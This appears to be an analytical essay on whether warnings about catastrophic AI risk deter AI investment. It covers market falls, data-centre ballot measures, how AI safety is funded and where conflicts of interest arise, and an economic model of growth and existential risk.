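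Commentators blamed a much larger fall in October on financial concerns. An index of chip companies lost 15.7% over eight trading days, its longest losing streak since October 2008, amid worries about interest rates and the cost of financing data centres, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq climbs as chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *AI stocks rally ahead of Meta earnings*, attributes the fall to doubts about whether the AI boom could last. Investors who doubt that a data centre will pay for itself are afraid of losing money, and they would be just as afraid if AI were harmless. Counting every fall in AI shares as evidence that doom talk deters investment would therefore greatly exaggerate its effect.

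The big companies had not visibly cut their investment plans by October, but data centres take a long time to plan and build, so a few weeks is little time for any change to show. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run is a clearer example of safety concerns holding back spending on capabilities. Anthropic said it would use the time to improve security and alignment. If it does, the delay will raise the share of its effort that goes to safety.

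### Insurers and voters

Insurers have a more direct reason than shareholders to think about harm, since they pay for it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude liabilities arising from AI. A firm with such a policy would have to pay for its AI system's mistakes itself, which could put it off using AI at all, much as the threat of lawsuits drove polymer suppliers away from implants. It could also lead the firm to buy better controls. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to compare firms that lost their cover with similar firms that kept it.

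Insurers wrote these exclusions because they worry about ordinary claims, and above all about one faulty model causing thousands of them at once. The exclusions have little to do with extinction, which nobody can usefully insure against. Insurers would worry about faulty models even if no chief executive had ever mentioned extinction.

Local voters have restricted investment more openly. On 3 November 2026, they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

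This is the best evidence that public hostility can block AI investment in particular places. But it is weak evidence for Huang's claim, because opponents mostly objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. People can want AI to succeed and still oppose a data centre near their homes. Fear of catastrophe may have won the campaigns some votes, and a survey of voters in those towns could test that. If companies build elsewhere instead, the measures would move investment more than reduce it. Total investment would fall only if suitable sites became scarce or much more expensive.

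The two kinds of objection also lead to different remedies. A company can address complaints about electricity bills by paying for its own power supply, and complaints about water by changing its cooling system, but neither change makes an AI model less likely to escape its developers' control.

### Whether talk of doom sells AI

Many critics of the industry share Gizmodo's view that warnings of catastrophe advertise the product. If they are right, such warnings attract money, the opposite of what Huang believes.

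In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) asks whether the September warnings were hype meant to attract more investment. She notes that the people who profit from AI are likely to profit from AI safety too, though she concedes that AI shares had fallen. Her main charge, which does not depend on investors, is that existential risk is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of AI. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

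The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions lie beyond ordinary understanding. The myth implies that AI must be especially dangerous and that its makers are the people to ask about it. Ball thinks the technologists now seem to believe the myth themselves.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered the cynics in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He distinguishes the claims that companies are hyping their products, that they are distracting people from present harms, and that they want regulation that would shut out smaller rivals. He calls all of them "clearly false".

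His first argument is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research given higher priority. He also points to people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

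Alexander's second argument is that the lab leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. His September 2026 proposal is recognisably the same idea. Alexander adds that these schemes would be "incredibly dumb" as corporate plots.

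The record from 2013 and 2017 is strong evidence that Amodei's worry is sincere, because the company it might have promoted did not exist yet. Some labs were founded because of such fears. The survey is good evidence that the worry extends well beyond company staff, though it cannot show that the worry is correct. Ball would reply that skill at building AI does not make someone an authority on how it will affect society.

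But a chief executive who sincerely believes that his product could end the world may still attract investors by saying so. Alexander's evidence therefore refutes the accusation of a plot but leaves Ball's version largely unaffected, because that version does not require anyone to be lying.

We can test how warnings affect investors without knowing why companies issue them. If warnings made AI look more valuable, shares in AI companies should rise when prominent people issue them, but chipmakers' shares fell on 14 September. That counts against the simplest form of the claim but is not decisive, because Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies accused of advertising, had no publicly traded shares that day. Their warnings also came with a proposal to slow down, which would reduce chip sales however impressive the products were. A better test would be a warning without such a proposal, such as the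 one-sentence statement that the heads of the major AI companies signed in 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The distraction claim has less support. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment counts against it, and AP-NORC found roughly equal demand for protecting workers and for keeping AI under human control. Less than two months after the September warnings, voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they could. If the warnings were meant to distract those voters from water and electricity bills, they failed.

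Huang also accuses labs of wanting rules to keep out competitors. The details of the rules are a better test of this than anyone's sincerity. Requirements that cost every company the same amount would favour large firms, but if they applied only to the most powerful models, they would fall mainly on the labs asking for them.

Huang and the critics who see doom talk as marketing could both be right, but only about different investors. A pension fund deciding whether to lend money for a data centre may be put off by a warning that excites a venture capitalist, who can lose only what he puts in but could gain a hundred times as much. Researchers could test this by showing professional investors descriptions of an AI company, identical except that half include a warning from its founder that the technology might be catastrophic, and asking how much they would invest.

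## Where money for AI safety comes from

Huang's argument also requires safety spending to fall when investment in AI falls. Whether it does depends on who pays for safety work. Philanthropists, frontier labs, governments and companies that sell safety tools all fund it, and a slump in AI investment would hit some of them much harder than others.

### Philanthropy before and during the boom

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, launched it and have supplied most of its money. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing more people into the work) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to commit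 over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025.

The table compares it with other funders. The 2026 figures are all estimates or the funders' own plans, and an asterisk marks the 2025 figures that are estimates. Coefficient's 2025 figure is higher here because it is the total of all public grants from two of its funds, which probably cover a little more than the three categories above.

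| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million* | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million* | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
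| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million | 2 |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | 1 |

Some of these numbers are rough. Longview's running total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the estimate doubles that half-year gain. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is little more than a guess, because the $1 billion it plans to give away in 2026 covers all its causes.

Together, these funders expect to give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026, more than triple the total of about $540 million for 2025. Some money is counted twice because funders also give to one another. Capital spending by the four biggest technology companies was on course to rise by only about 80%, so philanthropic money for safety would grow from about 0.13% of that spending to 0.24%. That is still tiny, but Huang's argument depends on the safety share staying the same when fear rises, and the philanthropic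 part of that share would nearly double in a year.

Coefficient Giving cites two reasons for its hurry, only one of which is fear. Its head of AI safety grants now thinks that AI could transform the world within a few years and that the world isn't ready. Coefficient also expects a wave of new donations from people made rich by AI, and wants research groups to start growing now so that they can use the money well when it arrives. Huang's opponents can cite the first reason in support of their view, and Huang can cite the second.

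Fear of AI risk was enough to start the funding for AI safety, but the large sums arrived only with the boom. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, recalls that people found AI safety "really weird" when Coefficient took it up about ten years ago. He and his colleagues thought a catastrophe was unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The money for those early grants came from Facebook, not from AI companies. Spending on AI safety was still very small, at about $9 million worldwide in 2017 by one estimate.

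### Donations in Anthropic shares

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. About half its employees also pledge shares to charity, and the company matches each share they give with up to three of its own. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that these commitments were worth $156 billion on 19 November, when the shares traded at about $95. Four days later the shares closed at $87.64, and the same commitments were worth $144 billion.

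Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the initial share price of $83. But in its filing for the share sale, the company described those pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

The fund can grow faster than the share price. Under the rule in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value. If the price rose from $83 to $124.50 and the board used that power, the fund would own 7% of a company worth 50% more. Its holding, and so the money available for giving, would more than double, from about $70 billion to about $148 billion.

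Berger projects about $40 billion a year in new philanthropy across the whole sector if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The projection is based on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the two listings would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Berger's figure follows if donors spend 10% of that each year. Many foundations spend more slowly, and Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, notes that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

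The $40 billion also covers every cause, from malaria to animal welfare. Nobody knows how much would go to AI safety, though even 5% would be $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026. Anthropic's own fund may contribute little of that, because the company keeps its safety research in-house and has suggested other uses for the fund, such as helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

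So Huang is right that a fall in AI valuations would shrink a large pool of potential safety money, but the effect depends on whose valuation falls. On 23 November the Nasdaq rose about 6% on the news that Nvidia had reinstated Huang as chief executive, while Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%. Investment in AI as a whole could hold up while the donors who care most about safety lost money, or the reverse.

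The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX showed how quickly this kind of funding can disappear. Between February and August 2022, its charitable arm, the Future Fund, gave about $32 million to AI safety, when Open Philanthropy was giving about $73 million a year. FTX went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of recent grants had to return them. Coefficient has since become less dependent on its founders. Tuna told Stanford University's philanthropy centre, Stanford PACS, that Coefficient directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. If those donors also hold AI shares, a slump in those shares would affect them all at once.

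### What the labs spend on themselves

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson found that about 373 people, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, worked full-time on safety, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that investment in such roles looked like "a rounding error" compared with the money for making AI more powerful.

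Her count isn't enough to determine how much the labs spend on safety. Mentat objects that it has no clear definition of safety work and lumps together a team of two or three at xAI and one of about 200 at OpenAI. It may leave out an engineer who spends half the week making a model refuse dangerous requests. Salaries are also only part of the cost, since safety experiments can use a lot of expensive computing power.

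Huang's figure of 20% for safety evaluation is about six times Olson's. Both figures can be right only if the average safety employee accounts for roughly seven times as much money as the average employee outside safety. More likely, Huang and Olson are counting different things.

Spending on AI safety is hard to separate from commercial spending. In explaining its fund, Anthropic says that its safety and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) has both a public benefit and "for-profit value". Customers will pay for a model that does what they ask and doesn't leak their data, so a lab would fund some of this work even if nobody feared a catastrophe, and could afford more of it as its sales grew. This is good evidence for Huang's view. The commercial motive is weaker for research on dangers that customers haven't yet faced.

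Anthropic, at least, has cash it could use to keep funding that research if its share price fell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. But it had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. If sales disappointed, those bills would leave less money for everything else, including safety.

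Ordinary shareholders would have little power to force a cut in safety spending. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a trust with no financial interest in the company generally elects most of the board, and a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic must also weigh its shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects. This arrangement protects safety spending only as long as the people in charge want to protect it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing.

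Anthropic told investors that its stance on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). A lab that talks openly about danger can attract donors and recruits, but it can also lose political favour.

### Governments and sellers of safety tools

Government money depends much less on AI share prices. Britain, the United States and several other countries have set up tax-funded institutes that study and test advanced AI. Public alarm can therefore affect these budgets through politics, without first affecting investors. The sums have sometimes been modest. The US National Science Foundation's AI safety research programme for 2023 and 2024 totalled $20 million, a quarter of which came from Open Philanthropy.

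By contrast, companies that sell safety tools gain from fear only while it doesn't drive too many customers away, just as makers of CT scanners do. Nvidia's platform for controlling AI agents, for instance, earns money only if businesses use agents.

### If AI valuations fell by half

The same crash could have very different effects depending on its cause. In this invented example, total investment (*I*) starts at $400 billion and safety spending (*S*) at $2.0 billion, so the safety share (*s*) is 0.5%. Valuations then halve, and investment halves with them.

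| | Before | After a financial slump | After a frightening accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs' own safety work | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Donors with AI wealth | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Governments and other donors | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Safety spending (*S*) | $2.0 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Total investment (*I*) | $400 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |
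| Safety share (*s*) | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

In the financial slump, perhaps after a rise in interest rates, people are no more worried about AI than before. Labs and donors spend the same fractions of their shrunken budgets and fortunes on safety, and total safety spending falls by 40%. After the accident, labs and donors double those fractions and governments spend 50% more, so total safety spending rises by 10% even though the industry has lost half its value.

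The accident is closer to Huang's case, because his argument is about investment that fear itself drives away. The assumption that everyone responds so strongly is generous. Donors also can't keep it up for long, because giving away a fifth of a fortune every year leaves only about a third of it after five years, unless the rest grows. A milder response, with labs and donors raising their fractions by half, would leave safety spending at $1.8 billion even with the same extra government money.

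The industry would also be smaller and might need less safety work. If the need shrinks in proportion to investment (*k* = 1 in the earlier notation), safety spending covers more of it, even in the financial slump. Huang would reply that the models already in use remain dangerous after the money is gone, and someone still has to fix them.

### When firms run short of cash

The best evidence for Huang comes from ordinary workplaces. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016) found that injury rates at American firms rose with the firms' debt. Rates also rose after unexpected drops in cash flow and fell after unexpected gains. Firms with more injuries were worth substantially less, so cutting safety spending does not seem to have saved money in the long run. Managers seem to cut it when they need cash now and the accidents will come later. Economists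 have looked for the same pattern in airlines' profits and accidents.

A lab with enormous computing bills resembles an indebted firm, because it must pay them regardless of its revenue. That makes it easy to postpone research on a danger that may be years away. If alarm about AI risk made investors refuse such a lab new money, its safety work could well suffer.

The comparison is limited because Cohn and Wardlaw's result concerns firms that cannot easily pay for what they are already doing, rather than small firms. If fear led labs to plan fewer data centres, they would have less money but also fewer bills, and the study gives no reason to expect worse safety from them. A scare before a lab signs its contracts should therefore do less damage to safety than one that comes afterwards.

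When workers are injured, their employer pays for some of the harm through compensation, lost work and higher wages, but an AI lab would pay for only a tiny part of a worldwide catastrophe. Extra cash may therefore do less to prevent harm to other people than harm to a company's own workers, and a rich lab could spend it on a more powerful model instead.

### People, computing power and access

More money improves safety only if somebody can use it. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. As the table shows, Coefficient's 70 staff each have to place about $14 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation's two staff would have to place $125 million each.

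AI safety has long been short of grantmakers and of projects ready to fund. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the organization had too few grantmakers and struggled to hire more. When he and his colleagues looked for opportunities they had missed, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start.

Coefficient has responded by deciding faster and making larger grants. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It has recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they have bad goals. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160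 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

The terms of that last grant reflect the same shortages. Resolution is sure of only $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. It pays far more than universities or most charities but cannot match the equity that frontier labs offer. It needs computing power for experiments and for running AI models that help with the research. Resolution argues that these models have only recently become good enough to make real progress on alignment theory. If so, some of the money spent on making AI more capable has also made safety research more productive, as Huang would expect.

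But the labs' wealth also makes safety research more expensive, because labs and safety groups compete for the same researchers and chips. A fall in valuations would shrink the pay packages that draw researchers into the labs and might make computing power cheaper. An independent group with a secure grant could then do more with each dollar, so a 40% fall in safety spending might reduce safety work by less than 40%. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

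Access to a lab's work is harder to buy, because an outside group can't inspect an unreleased model or the records of a failed test unless the lab agrees. Redwood helped investigate the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI asked it to. Amodei's plan to put evaluators inside every lab would help with access in a way that more grants would not.

### Can AI wealth pay for independent scrutiny?

Redwood's investigation is also a good test of independence. Coefficient helped Redwood get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood would "clearly" not exist without philanthropy. He also said that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves.

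This ties independent scrutiny of AI companies to those companies' financial success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, calls it "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", comparing it to a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Most of Coefficient's past money came from a Facebook fortune, so the description fits the expected wave of donations better than it fits earlier funding.

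Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. So Redwood, which depends on a funder with ties to Anthropic, helped investigate Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected Redwood's findings, and OpenAI itself chose Redwood. An equally damaging investigation of Anthropic would be a harder test of Redwood's independence.

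Berger insists that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Pollard reports that Tuna and Moskovitz have moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so that they don't profit personally. That removes the motive of personal gain, but a charity can still want its shares to rise for generous reasons. Coefficient has promised future proceeds from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that buys malaria nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). If those investments lose value, the charity will have less money for nets.

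The conflict of interest is clearest at the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. If the foundation funded research showing that OpenAI's next model was too dangerous to release, it could lose far more on its shares than it had spent on the grant. In September 2026 it added Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, to its board. His expertise should help the foundation recognise good safety work, but it still has a financial interest in OpenAI.

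Funders' beliefs can also bias the research in the other direction. People who give money because they fear AI will prefer researchers who take that fear seriously, and those researchers may be slow to conclude that the danger is small. Smith notes that industry critics who consider the fears overblown have targeted Coefficient. Its grantees can therefore face pressure both to go easy on particular companies and to be pessimistic about AI in general.

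A safety group is safer with several funders than with one. FAR.AI, a safety research group, raised over $30 million in 2025 from backers including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Resolution's only funder for now is Coefficient, though it hopes to add others. Multi-year grants also help, because a group with two years' money in the bank can publish bad news without worrying about next month's salaries.

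The most direct remedy is for donors to sell their AI shares and hold other assets. A critical report could then no longer shrink the fund that paid for it, and a crash in AI shares would not cut the safety budget. The terms of the share sale bar Anthropic's founders from selling most of their holdings for up to a year.

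## Whether faster growth leads societies to buy more safety

A lab can change its safety budget within a year. Over decades, economic growth may matter more than such changes, because richer people can afford to give up more for safety. If so, Huang could be right about the long run even if he is wrong about investors.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) develops this argument mathematically. Philip Trammell is an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment firm. They study existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Other economists had asked how much of this risk people should accept for the sake of growth, but assumed that a society that stopped developing would be perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if any dangerous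 technology already exists, stopping development is risky too. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

Most of the mathematics below comes from an earlier version, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) published under the same title. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supported that work, so it has funded an argument against slowing down as well as warnings about AI risk.

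### Why standing still can be fatal

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. Adding it up over all future time gives the cumulative risk, *X*. The probability *P* of never suffering a catastrophe is then

*P* = e^(−*X*)

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard rate of 1% a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. The chance is below 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once.

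Even a low hazard rate makes catastrophe certain eventually if it stays constant. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 0.005%. Long-term survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough to keep *X* finite.

State risk is danger that lasts for as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have originated the distinction between this and the risk of moving to a new level, according to EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. With state risk, cumulative risk depends on how dangerous each level is and how long people spend there:

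*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) × (d*t*/d*A*) d*A*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *δ*(*A*) is the hazard rate at that level, and d*t*/d*A* is the time it takes to advance by one unit. Faster progress shortens that time but doesn't change the hazard rate at each level. Suppose one stretch of development takes 50 years and has a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, adding 0.10 to cumulative risk. At double the pace, it takes 25 years and adds 0.05, so the chance of getting through it safely rises from about 90% to 95%.

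Acceleration can still look like a mistake to the people living through it. If the hazard rate was going to be 0.1% a year this decade and 0.3% a year in the next, a ten-year leap forward triples the danger over the coming decade, but it also removes the 0.1% a year from the total. In a conference talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) noted that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down. This is odd, because many people who want a slowdown say they want it for the sake of the distant future.

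Returning to an earlier stage of development doesn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If such shocks happened often enough, one of the standoffs would presumably end in war.

So far, nothing in the argument shows that the hazard rate will ever fall. If it doesn't, catastrophe is eventually certain, however fast growth is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore need a reason to expect that more advanced societies will be safer.

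### How wealth buys safety

Their reason is that rich people value safety more. They write the hazard rate as

*δ* = *δ̄* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

The technology level *A* also sets the most that people could consume. They keep a share *x* of that and give up the rest for safety, so actual consumption is *A* × *x*. A society with *x* = 1 gives up nothing, while one with *x* = 0.7 gives up 30% of what it could consume, perhaps by paying for pandemic detection or banning a profitable but dangerous production method. The constant *δ̄* sets the overall scale.

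Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that *α* is positive, so technology becomes more dangerous if nobody does anything about it. They also assume that *β* is greater than 1, which means that the first sacrifices reduce risk the most, and greater than *α*, which means that a growing society can become safer without becoming poorer. For example, if *α* = 1 and *β* = 2, and technology doubles while consumption stays the same, *x* halves. Better technology doubles the hazard rate and the lower *x* cuts it to a quarter, so overall it halves.

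An imaginary planner acting for the whole society chooses *x* by weighing consumption against survival. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them and their future is worth less, so the planner makes no sacrifices and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner starts to cut *x* and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve economists use to describe pollution that worsens as a country industrialises and falls once it is rich. Expecting faster growth also gives the planner a reason to sacrifice more consumption for safety now, because the future is then more valuable.

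Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, so welfare can grow without limit. When *γ* is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare approaches a ceiling.

At the best choice of *x*, the benefit of consuming 1% more must balance the harm from the extra danger. The benefit is proportional to consumption raised to the power 1 − *γ*. The harm is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of the future. This leads to three cases:

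- If *γ* is above 1, the benefit of extra consumption shrinks towards zero while the value of the future levels off. The hazard rate must therefore shrink towards zero too, and it does so fast enough to keep *X* finite.
- If *γ* is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is time. That is too slow, and *X* is infinite.
- If *γ* is below 1, the benefit and the value of the future grow at the same rate, so the planner tolerates a constant hazard rate for ever.

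Long-term survival therefore requires *γ* to exceed 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that it does, and use 1.5.

### A ten-year leap forward

Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year, *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. They set today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 work on climate change. The hazard rate keeps rising for roughly another 25 years and then declines. The chance of long-term survival from today onward is about 65%.

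If all technology suddenly leaps ten years ahead, people skip the danger of the next ten years, which starts at 0.1% a year and grows by 2% a year. Cumulative risk falls by 0.011. This multiplies the chance of survival by e^0.011, or 1.011, raising it by about 0.7 percentage points, to 65.7%.

A safety measure that permanently cut the hazard rate by a tenth would raise survival by about 2.9 points, four times as much as this enormous leap. The leap does so little because most of the danger lies much further ahead. With these numbers, over nine tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak, since the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4% a year and so takes more than 170 years to halve.

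Permanently faster growth reduces risk far more. If technology grew twice as fast from now on, people would spend half as long at each level of technology. Cumulative risk would at least halve, and the chance of survival would rise from 65% to at least 80%. This is the best argument for acceleration in the model, but it depends on sustained growth across the whole economy rather than a few years of heavy investment in one industry.

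The simulated society also gives up much of its consumption for safety. In the long run, technology grows by 2% a year but consumption by only 0.8%, because the planner devotes a growing share of potential output to reducing danger. A century after the sacrifices begin, people are giving up at least 70% of their possible consumption. By contrast, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, about a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure is far too low for their purposes, since it leaves out the consumption people forgo because of regulation. Even so, the society in their model is far more cautious than any that exists.

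### When safety keeps its own schedule

The result can reverse if safety measures don't respond to technology. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own counterexample, the hazard rate is *A* × *x*, and *x* improves on a fixed schedule:

*x* = (1 + *t*)^(−2)

Suppose technology grows slowly, as (1 + *t*)^0.5. The hazard rate is then (1 + *t*)^(−1.5), which adds up to 2 over all future time, so the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. If technology instead grows faster, as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the hazard rate is (1 + *t*)^(−0.5). This also falls towards zero, but so slowly that cumulative risk is infinite and survival is impossible.

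| Time elapsed | Cumulative risk, slow growth | Chance of survival | Cumulative risk, fast growth | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 37% | 2 | 14% |
| 8 | 1.3 | 26% | 4 | 2% |
| 24 | 1.6 | 20% | 8 | 0.03% |
| For ever | 2.0 | 14% | infinite | 0% |

Amodei's argument for giving prevention time to catch up resembles this example. But his view that 2023 was too early for a slowdown implies that progress in safety depends on how advanced the technology is as well as on how much time passes. The case for delay is stronger if progress depends mostly on time.

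The main result also assumes that all technologies advance together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that speeding up vaccines while discouraging the technologies for engineering viruses may well reduce risk more than any change in the overall pace. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan studies this choice of direction by asking how an AI lab should divide its computing power between capabilities, safety and customers. In a scenario where the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts it to 51% without delaying any new capability. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the comparison is informative. It shows that a lab could reduce risk substantially without speeding up or slowing down.

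Huang's claim is about investment in AI, which is much narrower than economic growth. If that money advances defences as quickly as dangers, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies. If it mainly buys more capable models and doesn't speed up the methods for controlling them, the counterexample fits better.

### Danger from the act of inventing

Transition risk is the danger from introducing a new technology. A laboratory that makes a new virus, or a company that trains an AI system with unknown properties, takes a risk at that moment, no matter how soon the next attempt follows.

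Trammell and Aschenbrenner also make the hazard rate depend on the pace of progress raised to a power *ζ*. If *ζ* = 1, doubling the pace doubles the hazard rate but halves how long it lasts, so speed makes no difference to the total risk, just as someone who has to pull the trigger six times in Russian roulette gains nothing by doing it slowly. If *ζ* is above 1, dangerous experiments are riskier when they happen together, perhaps because people have less time to notice that something has gone wrong.

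Consider a stretch of progress that would take ten years at a hazard rate of 1% a year, for a cumulative risk of 0.10. If the pace doubles and safety policy stays the same, the outcome depends on *ζ*:

| *ζ* | Hazard rate at double the pace | Years at risk | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | 1% | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 5 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 2% | 5 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 4% | 5 | 0.20 |

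Acceleration looks better when a planner reacts to the extra danger. Once the planner has begun making sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as *ζ* is below 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1), which is 5 for the values of *β* and *γ* in the simulation.

This is too generous, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge, because in their formula one sacrifice reduces the danger from every experiment under way. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works like this, since a single programme covers every laboratory in the area, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. AI safety probably includes both kinds of measure. A method for detecting deception could serve every model, but somebody still has to test each new model.

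Stopping altogether is safest if all risk is transition risk, but any state risk makes it eventually fatal. When both kinds of risk exist, the safest speed can lie between stopping and going ever faster. The newest version of the paper considers a hazard rate that rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that going ever faster may then no longer be safest, but that the safest growth rate is still above zero if any state risk exists.

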